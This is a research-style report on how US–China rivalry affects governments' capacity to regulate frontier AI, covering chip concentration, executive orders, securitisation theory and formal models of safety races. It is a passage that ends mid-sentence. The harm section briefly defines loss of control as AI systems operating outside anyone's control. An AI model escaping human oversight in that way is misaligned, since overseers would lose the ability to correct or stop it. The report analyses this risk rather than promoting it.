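# How Geopolitical Rivalry Shapes Governments' Ability to Regulate Frontier AI

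## What does it take to regulate frontier AI, and what does rivalry change?

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, agreements and official practices that governments use to try to limit harm from the most capable AI models. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models. Their home governments also want the models for their armed forces, intelligence services and economic growth, and Washington and Beijing each watch what the other's companies achieve. That rivalry affects which dangers a government regulates, which legal powers it uses, and how much delay or expense it will impose on its own firms.

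A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, summarise research and answer legal questions, whereas older systems did one job each. Because the definition is relative, the models it covers change as AI advances. Companies that made safety commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul similarly defined frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones (quoted in *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, 2026).

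A law needs a fixed threshold, and legislators have mostly based it on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the two best-known figures. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a former US order, Executive Order 14110, required reports above 10<sup>26</sup>. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, also set a threshold of $100 million in training cost. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes such thresholds as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what can be measured. Compute is fairly easy to measure but is a less reliable indicator of danger, and it has become less reliable still as developers get more of their gains from refining a model after the first big training run.

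### What a frontier model takes to build

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the model's internal connections whenever the model makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with human feedback and with problems whose answers a computer can check. The result is a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. Some developers publish the weights, making the model "open-weight", and can no longer withdraw it afterwards.

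Chip production is the part of the process concentrated in the fewest companies. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that chips designed by the American company Nvidia provide about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all leading AI chips. Three firms make most of the fast memory inside them, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that etch their finest features. Since October 2022 the United States has used this concentration against China through broad export controls (legal limits on sending goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons) on advanced AI chips.

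The chips then need buildings and electricity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the biggest site, which serves Anthropic and Amazon at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Energy is a small part of the cost, but chips are useless where the grid cannot supply it. A 2024 Epoch AI study attributed 47–67% of the cost of developing a frontier model to hardware, 29–49% to research staff and 2–6% to energy.

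Few organisations can pay for all this, and they are concentrated in a few countries. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, and five American companies held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong. Companies produced more than nine in ten of the notable models.

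This concentration helps regulators because they have few firms to watch, and few factories supply those firms. But it may not last. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues from a model of diminishing returns that the advantage of very large training runs shrinks over time, so limits on compute may not keep powerful abilities scarce. Followers can also spend less than leaders, because they can skip much of the research once they learn what worked. Epoch AI estimated that only about a tenth of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 went into the final training runs of the models it released, and the rest went into experiments and other research. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, is another shortcut. Having the most chips is still an advantage at the frontier, but a control on the largest training runs may delay the spread of an ability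 without preventing it.

### One ability, two uses

A dual-use technology has both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. In April 2026 Anthropic previewed a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that finds highly complex software flaws. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that, by the company's count, the model had found thousands of flaws by June. A bank or hospital that learns of a flaw can repair it, but an intruder can use the same flaw to break in. Mythos Preview can help the intruder too, because it also works out how to exploit the flaws it finds.

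Developers cannot train a model to find software flaws only for defenders, but they and governments can control who gets the model first. Defenders need time because someone has to write a fix for each flaw and install it on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. Giving defenders early access is therefore a safety measure, but it also gives any state agencies included a tool for breaking into computers.

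### Six parts of regulatory capability

A government's regulatory capability, meaning its practical power to restrain developers, depends on legal authority, information, expertise, enforcement, reach over the relevant firms, and political will. Recent examples show what happens when each of these is missing.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to models with advanced cyber abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the framework authorises a mandatory licence or permit. An official who found something alarming in those 30 days could ask the developer to wait, but would need authority under another law to require a delay.

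Information about frontier models is scarce because developers have stopped publishing it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data or training time of several of their largest models, and Stanford HAI concludes that the most capable systems are now the least transparent. Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders know least about models that a company uses only internally. A government that waits for product launches will miss those models.

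Even a government with full access needs people who can interpret what they see. Because most of these people work for the companies, *From Principles to Rules* (2024) proposes that developers work out adequate safety practices themselves while regulators build up their own staff. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) had already warned of the risk in such an arrangement, which is that a regulator that knows much less than the industry can be captured and come to serve the firms it oversees. In response, the American and British governments have set up testing bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the AI Security Institute (AISI), respectively.

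Chip smuggling shows the difference between having a rule and enforcing it. Epoch AI estimates that, despite the export controls, smugglers had brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the AI compute in China.

Most countries have limited power over frontier AI developed abroad. A British or French regulator can restrict what an American company sells in Britain or France, but it cannot stop a training run in Texas. Once a Chinese developer has published a model's weights, there may be no company left for the regulator to give orders to.

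Political will can fail even when everything else is in place. According to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026), Trump was due to sign a broader version of the June order on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. The rejected draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some in the industry had pushed for 14. The June order settled on 30, though no new fact about the models explains the change.

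### The tools, from weakest to strongest

| Tool | What the developer has to do | What the government has to be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Keep its own promise | Notice when it does not |
| Disclosure duty | Report on its models, tests or sites | Compel reports and understand them |
| Liability | Pay for harm afterwards | Trace the harm to the model in court |
| Pre-deployment testing | Submit a model for examination before release | Test well, and quickly |
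| Licensing | Wait for approval | Refuse, and defend the refusal |
| Halt to training | Stop | Detect hidden training runs, at home and perhaps abroad |

Pledges are the most common tool. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025, and most of this activity was voluntary. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists several kinds of disclosure duty: notifying the government before a large training run, and reporting on security, big data centres, foreign cloud customers, and the results of safety tests.

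Liability rules hold a company responsible for harm but let it choose how to prevent that harm. In 1974 the US Congress limited what cardholders had to pay for fraudulent credit card charges. Payment networks could no longer pass those losses on, so they built one of the first commercial neural networks to detect suspicious purchases. *Regulate or Compete?*, published by Navigating AI Risks in 2023, uses this example to argue that regulation can direct innovation as well as slow it. Liability worked in this case because card fraud is frequent and each loss is small. But a company cannot pay for a catastrophe if the damage exceeds its assets, and a court hears the case only after the damage has occurred.

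Pre-deployment testing and licensing both happen before release, and people often confuse them. Testers examine a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, while a licensing authority can also refuse approval. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) identifies three points where a government could require approval: before training, before publication of the weights, and before customers get access. It draws on how American regulators oversee aircraft, medicines and nuclear power. A halt goes further than licensing because it forbids training above some level, however careful the developer has been.

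The ranking is only rough. A voluntary test that a company's largest customer expects may restrain it more than a reporting law that nobody enforces. But the stronger tools do cost developers more time, and they are the main target of the race argument, the claim that safety rules at home should be light because a rival state would otherwise take the lead. (A country's lead is how far its best models are ahead of another country's, usually given in months.)

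### Which harm, and which kind of competitiveness?

The strength of the race argument depends partly on the type of harm. Misuse is deliberate damage done with a model, such as breaking into a power company's network. An accident is an unintended failure, such as faulty code in a hospital system. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Evidence on these harms is uneven. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, but Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to December 2025, relied largely on laboratory studies, modelling and theory to assess loss of control.

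Rivalry affects the regulation of these harms differently. A government worried about misuse can keep a model from criminals and foreign states while its own agencies continue to use it, so much the same policy serves both safety and national advantage. Accidents and loss of control can begin with the government's own use, or inside a company it regards as a national champion, and keeping the model from rivals does not prevent them. A state in a contest would therefore probably regulate misuse first. Executive Order 14409 is consistent with this, since it covers models only for their cyber abilities.

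"Competitiveness" causes more confusion because it can mean either commercial success or strategic power. Commercial success covers revenue, customers and investment. Strategic power is what a state can do with AI in war, intelligence and the wider economy, and what it can prevent others from doing. The two are connected because revenue pays for chips, but they can differ widely. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Yet China produced 30 notable models in 2025, compared with America's 50. Strategic power also depends on how widely a country uses AI, which Navigating AI Risks rightly treated as separate from who invents it.

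Arguments about regulation often switch between companies' market position and national power. In 2021 a trade association whose members included Google, Amazon and Apple used a paper on national security to oppose antitrust bills in Congress, warning that the bills would undermine American leadership in technology. The bills certainly threatened the members' market position, but the claim that they threatened the country's power needed separate evidence. The same distinction applies to AI. If a rule delays a model's public release by a month, the developer loses a month of sales, but the state loses little if its own agencies can use the model in the meantime. A halt to training would set back both the developer and the state.

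### Regulator, customer and promoter

A government in a geopolitical rivalry regulates its AI companies, buys from them and promotes them against foreign competitors at the same time. Executive Order 14409 shows all three roles within three pages. Its first section commits the administration to "global AI dominance". Its second directs officials to help public agencies, hospitals and utilities get access to security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers. The NSA is the intelligence agency that both protects American government networks and breaks into foreign ones.

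The Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), the White House AI task force that Trump announced on October 4, 2026, has the same mix of members. Its heads are the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, and its members include the defense secretary (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It is to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's responsibility. Trump said its purpose was to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI (ABC News, 2026, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*).

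Some see an advantage in combining these roles. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) recommended that the US Commerce Department both promote the industry and manage its risks, so that one authority could weigh both and keep controls proportionate. This view has some merit, since a customer sees products early and can refuse to buy them, and officials who know the industry may write better rules. The worry is that regulation gives way when the roles conflict. Suppose government testers find that a new model is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. As regulators, they have a reason to delay it. Intelligence agencies have a reason to want it sooner, and the officials responsible for American leadership will ask what a Chinese company could do with the extra weeks. The central question is which of these considerations prevails, and whether rivalry really requires governments to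 choose as they do.

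## How does treating AI as a strategic asset change policy?

A strategic asset is something a state treats as a source of national power, to be built up and kept from rivals. Officials who see frontier AI this way judge a safety rule partly by how it affects their country's position against China. They may refuse a rule that they would accept for cars or medicines, and may also impose restrictions that they would not place on ordinary products. Political scientists call this shift securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that measures outside normal politics become acceptable.

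### How an issue becomes a security threat

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave securitization theory its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They asked how people come to agree that something is a threat, setting aside whether it really is one. Baele and Thomson describe the usual sequence in *Securitization Theory*. A "securitising actor" tells an audience that something threatens the survival of what the audience values (the "referent object"), and that the danger calls for urgent measures beyond the usual rules. If the audience accepts both the threat and the remedy, the issue is no longer handled through ordinary political bargaining. The attempt fails if the audience refuses.

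Wæver borrowed part of this idea from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that some sentences perform an act instead of describing one, as "I do" does at a wedding. A leader who calls something a matter of security likewise claims a special right to deal with it by any means necessary. Wæver distrusted such claims because leaders can use them to escape democratic scrutiny.

In American AI policy, those declaring a threat include presidents, cabinet secretaries and companies. The theory allows for companies in this role, since Buzan and his co-authors counted lobbyists and pressure groups as possible securitising actors. Most of these speakers say that American power is at risk, and some say that democracy is. They usually name Chinese AI as the danger, but in spring 2026 some officials pointed to an American model. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one weeks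 later* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street chief executives about Claude Mythos. Rules on American developers look like self-harm when the danger is Chinese AI, because those developers are part of the defence, but when the danger is an American model, its developer is the obvious party to control.

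Who has to be convinced depends on the measure. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) distinguishes moral support from a formal mandate, and calls the audience that can grant the power to act the "enabling audience". Parliament's support was enough for Tony Blair to invade Iraq in 2003, even though the British public did not back his case. In the United States, a law on AI licensing needs Congress, but an executive order needs only the president, so the enabling audience can be one person whom advocates can reach directly.

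The last step is the extraordinary measure. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) mentions security agencies' power to classify information and decide who may join strategic AI programmes, and it treats visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as a product of securitisation. These measures fit the theory well because each gives the state more power. The race argument fits less well, because its supporters invoke an emergency to ask the state to regulate domestic companies less.

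### Go faster, or guard it better

The belief that AI will decide national power supports two different policies. One is to remove rules so that domestic companies can move faster. The other is to control who gets chips, model weights and research. The non-proliferation chapter of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), for example, covers export controls, security features built into chips, and better protection of information.

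Protecting AI as a strategic asset can cost companies as much as safety regulation does. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) cites $8 billion in sales that Nvidia expected to lose in one quarter of 2025 because of new export restrictions. Some protections also make AI safer by keeping model weights away from thieves who could misuse them. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims, and it can hamper government testers. In *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Kahn (2026) notes that the experts at CAISI do not necessarily have access to classified information that would help them assess a model.

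### The race argument in Washington

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by the AI policy publication Transformer, dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017. That year China's State Council set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. His notes for that testimony, which Abiri quotes, describe US technology companies as a "key asset for America" and warn that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

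The US government adopted the idea of AI as a strategic asset for its own purposes. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration followed with chip controls in October 2022 and, a year later, Executive Order 14110, which included a reporting duty for AI developers. Biden's officials were preoccupied with China but still thought domestic safety rules were worth having.

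Trump continued to treat AI as a strategic asset but dropped Biden's rules. Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), signed on January 23, made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump had revoked Biden's AI order three days earlier, and he now ordered officials to find and undo anything done under it that stood in the way of the new policy. He also gave senior advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The text does not name China, and the word "safe" occurs only in the title of Biden's order.

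Vice President JD Vance took the argument abroad on February 11, 2025, at the AI summit in Paris. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said (The Washington Times, 2025), arguing for fewer rules and for building power plants and chip factories. He also called for guarding AI more closely, warning that authoritarian regimes had stolen it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance, and cautioning allies against partnering with them.

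In March 2025 companies sent the White House their advice on the action plan. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government in place of a patchwork of state rules. It mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, in arguing for faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Amazon said open markets served national security best. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but also to ensure that federal agencies could quickly assess any powerful AI system. Apart from Anthropic's request on assessment, the companies' views of what national security required closely matched their commercial interests.

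The White House published the AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". It opens by claiming that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits (quoted in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson, 2026). Among other things, the plan proposed cutting red tape and deleting references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal safety frameworks. It is hard to see how the deletions would help the United States compete with China. Officials seem to have used the race argument partly to justify policies they favoured for other reasons.

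Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the starkest version of this argument when he ordered the military to use AI in a range of its own systems, where a failure could be lethal. He wrote that the risks of "not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people intend.) Vance had dismissed worry about safety as an obstacle to winning, but Hegseth accepted that the danger was real and still put speed first.

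### The order Trump postponed

On May 21, 2026, Trump called off the signing of the earlier version of Executive Order 14409, the one with the 90-day window, hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and said, "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way" (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). Officials had spent weeks negotiating the draft after Anthropic previewed Mythos, and Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support. *Who killed Trump's AI order* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that the draft expressly ruled out any mandatory licence.

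Why the president changed his mind is less certain. The Washington Post reported last-minute calls from David Sacks, Elon Musk and Zuckerberg, but Musk and Meta both denied the report, saying the conversations with Trump came only after the decision. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) gives a more mundane possible reason, that several chief executives could not attend. The best account of an actual objection is a Politico story, summarised by Kahn, in which Sacks reportedly told Trump that voluntary vetting would work as a licence in practice and slow down releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. The first concern bears on competition with China only if the delay would have been long enough to matter, and nobody in these reports estimated its length. The second is about domestic politics.

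Trump signed the 30-day version without a ceremony twelve days after the postponement. If the accounts of the draft are right, the final order kept the voluntary scheme but gave testers up to 60 fewer days with each model. The White House gave a different reason for the order's narrow scope this time, saying that oversight of all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

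Meanwhile the administration was doing something much closer to licensing. Kahn reports that the White House, citing national security, stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. On the day Trump signed the June order, Anthropic said it had added another 150 organisations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, according to tests by OpenAI and the British AISI, yet the government examined the expansion of access to it less closely. Anthropic was in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract at the time, so it is difficult to tell whether the administration was acting on security concerns or a grudge. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute saw the same risk in the June order, warning in an interview with O'Brien that officials could "weaponize" their discretion over which models to review against companies they were clashing with.

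### Who made the case, and what they gained

Transformer found that many promoters of the race argument stood to profit from it. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was outspending the United States on AI, and later told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America "Must Win the AI War". Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Palantir, a data analysis company that makes similar arguments, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The New Yorker, cited by Transformer, reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work). Altman said that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up, but one official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

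Others wanted lighter regulation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose SB 1047 because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Meta funded a group that ran advertisements warning of a race with China. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund to back candidates friendly to the industry. It has raised more than $100 million.

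This evidence establishes motive and opportunity, but not that the Pentagon would have bought less AI or that California would have enacted SB 1047 if nobody had mentioned China. The industry also disagreed about export controls. Nvidia called them "misguided" and said that America wins by sharing its technology, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted them tightened because China might otherwise surpass the United States. Transformer is not a neutral source. It discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic and also funded two think tanks that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking.

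Officials also had reasons to worry that did not come from lobbyists. China had published its AI ambitions in 2017. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model in January 2025, four months after OpenAI showed that such models worked. Anthropic has documented that three Chinese developers used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to distil its models. Biden's officials also imposed chip controls that hurt one of America's most successful companies, which suggests they were not simply doing what industry told them, although other industry figures had recommended the controls.

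The strongest objection to this reply is that Washington may have misread what China wants. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that Beijing sees AI as a tool for its economic, political and social goals. China's main plan for AI does not mention AGI. This weakens the claim that the two countries are racing to build the same thing, but a rival that spreads capable AI through its factories and armed forces is still a serious one. The fear of Chinese capability was reasonable, but it does not follow that a particular American safety rule would make China stronger. Most of the speeches and submissions leave out that step.

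### The "Regulation Sacrifice"

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that governments should weaken or postpone regulation until they have secured the lead in AI, because each additional month gained does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight could. This view assumes that a lead lasts, that regulation noticeably slows developers, and that arriving first makes a country safer on balance.

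Few American politicians have gone as far as this definition, though Hegseth comes close. Senator Ted Cruz was attacking one kind of rule when he said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Many Democrats argued that good safeguards would help America lead, and Altman asked the Senate for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Abiri groups these positions together because they all subordinate regulation to the race. That fairly describes how people argue, but it blurs the difference between wanting no rules and wanting rules that burden developers little.

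Abiri's evidence consists largely of speeches, hearings and company submissions. It shows convincingly that the race argument is widespread in both parties and in the industry, and that people use it against specific proposals. It is less clear whether the argument changed the outcome. A president who dislikes regulation might have revoked Biden's order anyway and cited China because doing so was popular. In 2025, Congress did not enact a ten-year ban on state AI laws, although supporters said the country would lose to China without it. Abiri concedes that the evidence for Beijing is even more circumstantial, because outsiders cannot see the internal debate.

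Securitisation theory has no agreed test for when an audience has accepted that something is a threat, as Balzacq and colleagues observe. One proposal is to look for a change in policy, but this is circular if the same change is both the evidence that the rhetoric worked and the outcome the rhetoric is supposed to explain. The May 2026 postponement is better evidence than most speeches because Trump said that day that he was rejecting a particular text to protect the lead over China, and a weaker text followed. However, the reported lobbying and the scheduling problem leave room for other explanations.

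### What decides between speed and control

The Biden and Trump administrations differed more in AI policy than in rhetoric. One difference between them was their idea of victory. According to Transformer, key Biden officials worried that whoever reached AGI first would gain lasting dominance, so they tried to deny China the chips needed to build it. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near. For Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", which is a reason to sell chips abroad.

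*High vs. Low AGI* suggests that abstract threats are easy to securitise because the public has no experience that would contradict them. The response to Mythos suggests that a concrete demonstration can work at least as well. The Trump administration had spent its first year dismantling Biden's safety policy, but it began drafting a testing scheme within weeks of seeing what the model could do to software. Its first instinct was to control access, as one would expect when an ability looks like a weapon.

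Existing institutions shape how governments respond. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) analysed which terms occur near one another in official AI texts from 2023 to 2025. "Safety" was most closely tied to robustness and reliability in American documents, to health in European ones, and to stability in Chinese ones (the Chinese *anquan* means both safety and security). Guo and Zhang conclude that governments use the same word for different things and rely on the tools they already have: product certification in Europe, sector-by-sector risk management in America, and content supervision in China. Word patterns are only indirect evidence of what officials do, and the American texts included Biden's order, which Trump has since revoked. Still, the finding helps explain why a shared sense of threat has not produced similar rules.

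Policy depends a lot on which agency is in charge of testing AI models. While officials were negotiating the May draft, the Commerce Department wanted to keep leading the testing through CAISI, and the intelligence agencies wanted that role. Commerce has an interest in American companies selling their models, while an intelligence agency has more interest in learning what a model can do before a foreign government does, and in keeping that knowledge secret. The June order gave the intelligence agencies a win by leaving the choice of models to the NSA director.

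## Does rivalry reward states that cut safety?

The race argument assumes that a careful state loses ground to a careless one. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of technology races to work out when this is true and whether the careless state ends up better off. The models are simple, and nobody has measured their main quantities for AI, so governments can use them to see what follows from an assumption but not to estimate how likely a disaster is.

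### The basic model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

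A team receives 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. Vice President Vance, quoted by Arbel and Tokson, warned that if America paused, Americans could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." An official who means this literally has an *e* close to 1, or possibly above 1, which the model does not cover.

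Now take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the difference between them the gap. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by dropping its own safety just below *s* − gap, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − gap. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). Undercutting therefore pays when

*s* − gap > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > gap/*e*.

The leader can choose a safety level up to gap/*e* and still win. A higher level would let the follower overtake. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader chooses *s* = min(1, gap/*e*), which is the paper's result.

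| Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 50% |

In the first row, if the leader tried for a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3, and it would prefer that to conceding for a payoff of 0.1. So the leader stays at 0.25, and the follower's payoff is 0.05. If the follower could somehow promise not to undercut, the leader would choose total safety, and the follower would get 0.2, four times as much. Rivalry rewards the threat to cut safety in the sense that neither team can ignore it, but both end up worse off.

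The model gives some support to the case for a country staying far ahead of its rivals, because a bigger gap lets the leader be more careful. But this helps only if the leader uses its lead to improve safety. Halving the enmity between rivals has the same effect as doubling the gap.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know only their own capability, and when they do not know even that. They thought total ignorance was close to the real position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. With enmity at 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

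| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows neither its own strength nor its rivals' has little reason to cut safety. If teams know only their own strength, the weak ones cut safety because that is their best chance of winning. If everyone's strength is public, the danger comes from a team close behind the leader, which is common. The order of the last two rows can reverse, since making strengths public may be safer than keeping them private when enmity is low and cutting safety greatly improves a team's position. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own strength and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut safety, and they are less likely to win against more rivals.

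All this assumes that the state with the highest score is certain to win. Research involves luck, so *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models the chance of winning as rising gradually with a state's advantage. A race's "decisiveness" is how steeply that chance rises. Under the paper's formula, a performance advantage of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 98% chance when it is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by more.

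Emery-Xu and his co-authors also found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high (above about 6 in the case they plot). Their example of dangerous secrecy is the 1950s missile race. Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production without showing the missiles, and the United States, believing itself far behind, built its own quickly. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. This is one of four cases they use to illustrate the model, so it is hardly a test of it. Still, a government that wants to keep its AI capabilities secret on safety grounds would have to believe that a small lead could settle the contest.

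### When cheaper safety makes a race more dangerous

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft, explains why safety research sometimes makes a race more dangerous. In its model, two states gradually learn about a technology. At each stage they can wait, deploy the most powerful version they know how to build, or, once they know enough, deploy a weaker version that they understand better.

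In one example, enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. If each deployment of the most powerful version has a greater than 20% chance of causing a disaster, both states hold back, and if the laggard catches up they use only the weaker version. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits. Below about 17%, both states deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the total chance of disaster, because both states would start using a version they had been avoiding. A further cut from 16% to 6% would lower the total, because they would already be using it.

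So making safety easier to achieve helps when rivals are already taking the biggest risks open to them, but it can hurt when fear restrains them. Higher enmity makes the first situation more likely. The potential harm is a reason to be wary of small safety improvements that make a frightening military system seem barely acceptable. It is a much weaker objection to safety work on models that companies will release regardless.

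In the same draft, a longer lead is not always safer. A laggard with no real chance of winning tends to give up, and one that has caught up can be somewhat cautious. A laggard that is still behind but could win may gamble if it badly wants to avoid losing. Policies that hold a rival back could put it in that position, or so far behind that it stops trying. The model cannot predict which would happen with China.

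*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines how the price of computing power affects safety when there is a "safety tax", the extra cost of an AI system that acts in line with human values over an equally capable one that does not. If the difficulty of making systems safe rises fast enough as they grow more powerful, cheap chips lead developers to build systems more powerful than they can control, and higher chip prices reduce the danger. For example, when safety and performance both grow with the square root of computing power, higher prices help if a 1% rise in performance lowers safety by more than 1%. If safety is easier to scale than that, higher prices do harm.

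Jensen and colleagues also tested subsidies for a single developer. A small subsidy can make the race more dangerous, but a very large one can put the developer so far ahead that it has the money and time to be careful. These results are patterns found by solving the model at many chosen points, not proofs. The case for a very large subsidy also assumes that the developer wants only to win. If it values more powerful AI for its own sake, as a state seeking military strength presumably would, it may use its lead to build more powerful AI instead of safer AI.

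### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Two games describe the position of a government that does not know whether its rival will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by being careless whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both were careful. In a stag hunt, each player wants to be careful if the other is careful, and careless if the other is careless. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

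One experimental game can produce either situation. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the rules. In each round two companies choose between safe development, which moves them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moves them one and a half. The race ends at an unpredictable point after at least five rounds, and the company in front takes a prize. Unsafe choices raise the chance of a setback that wipes out everything the company has earned. The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) give these averages for companies that are careful throughout or careless throughout:

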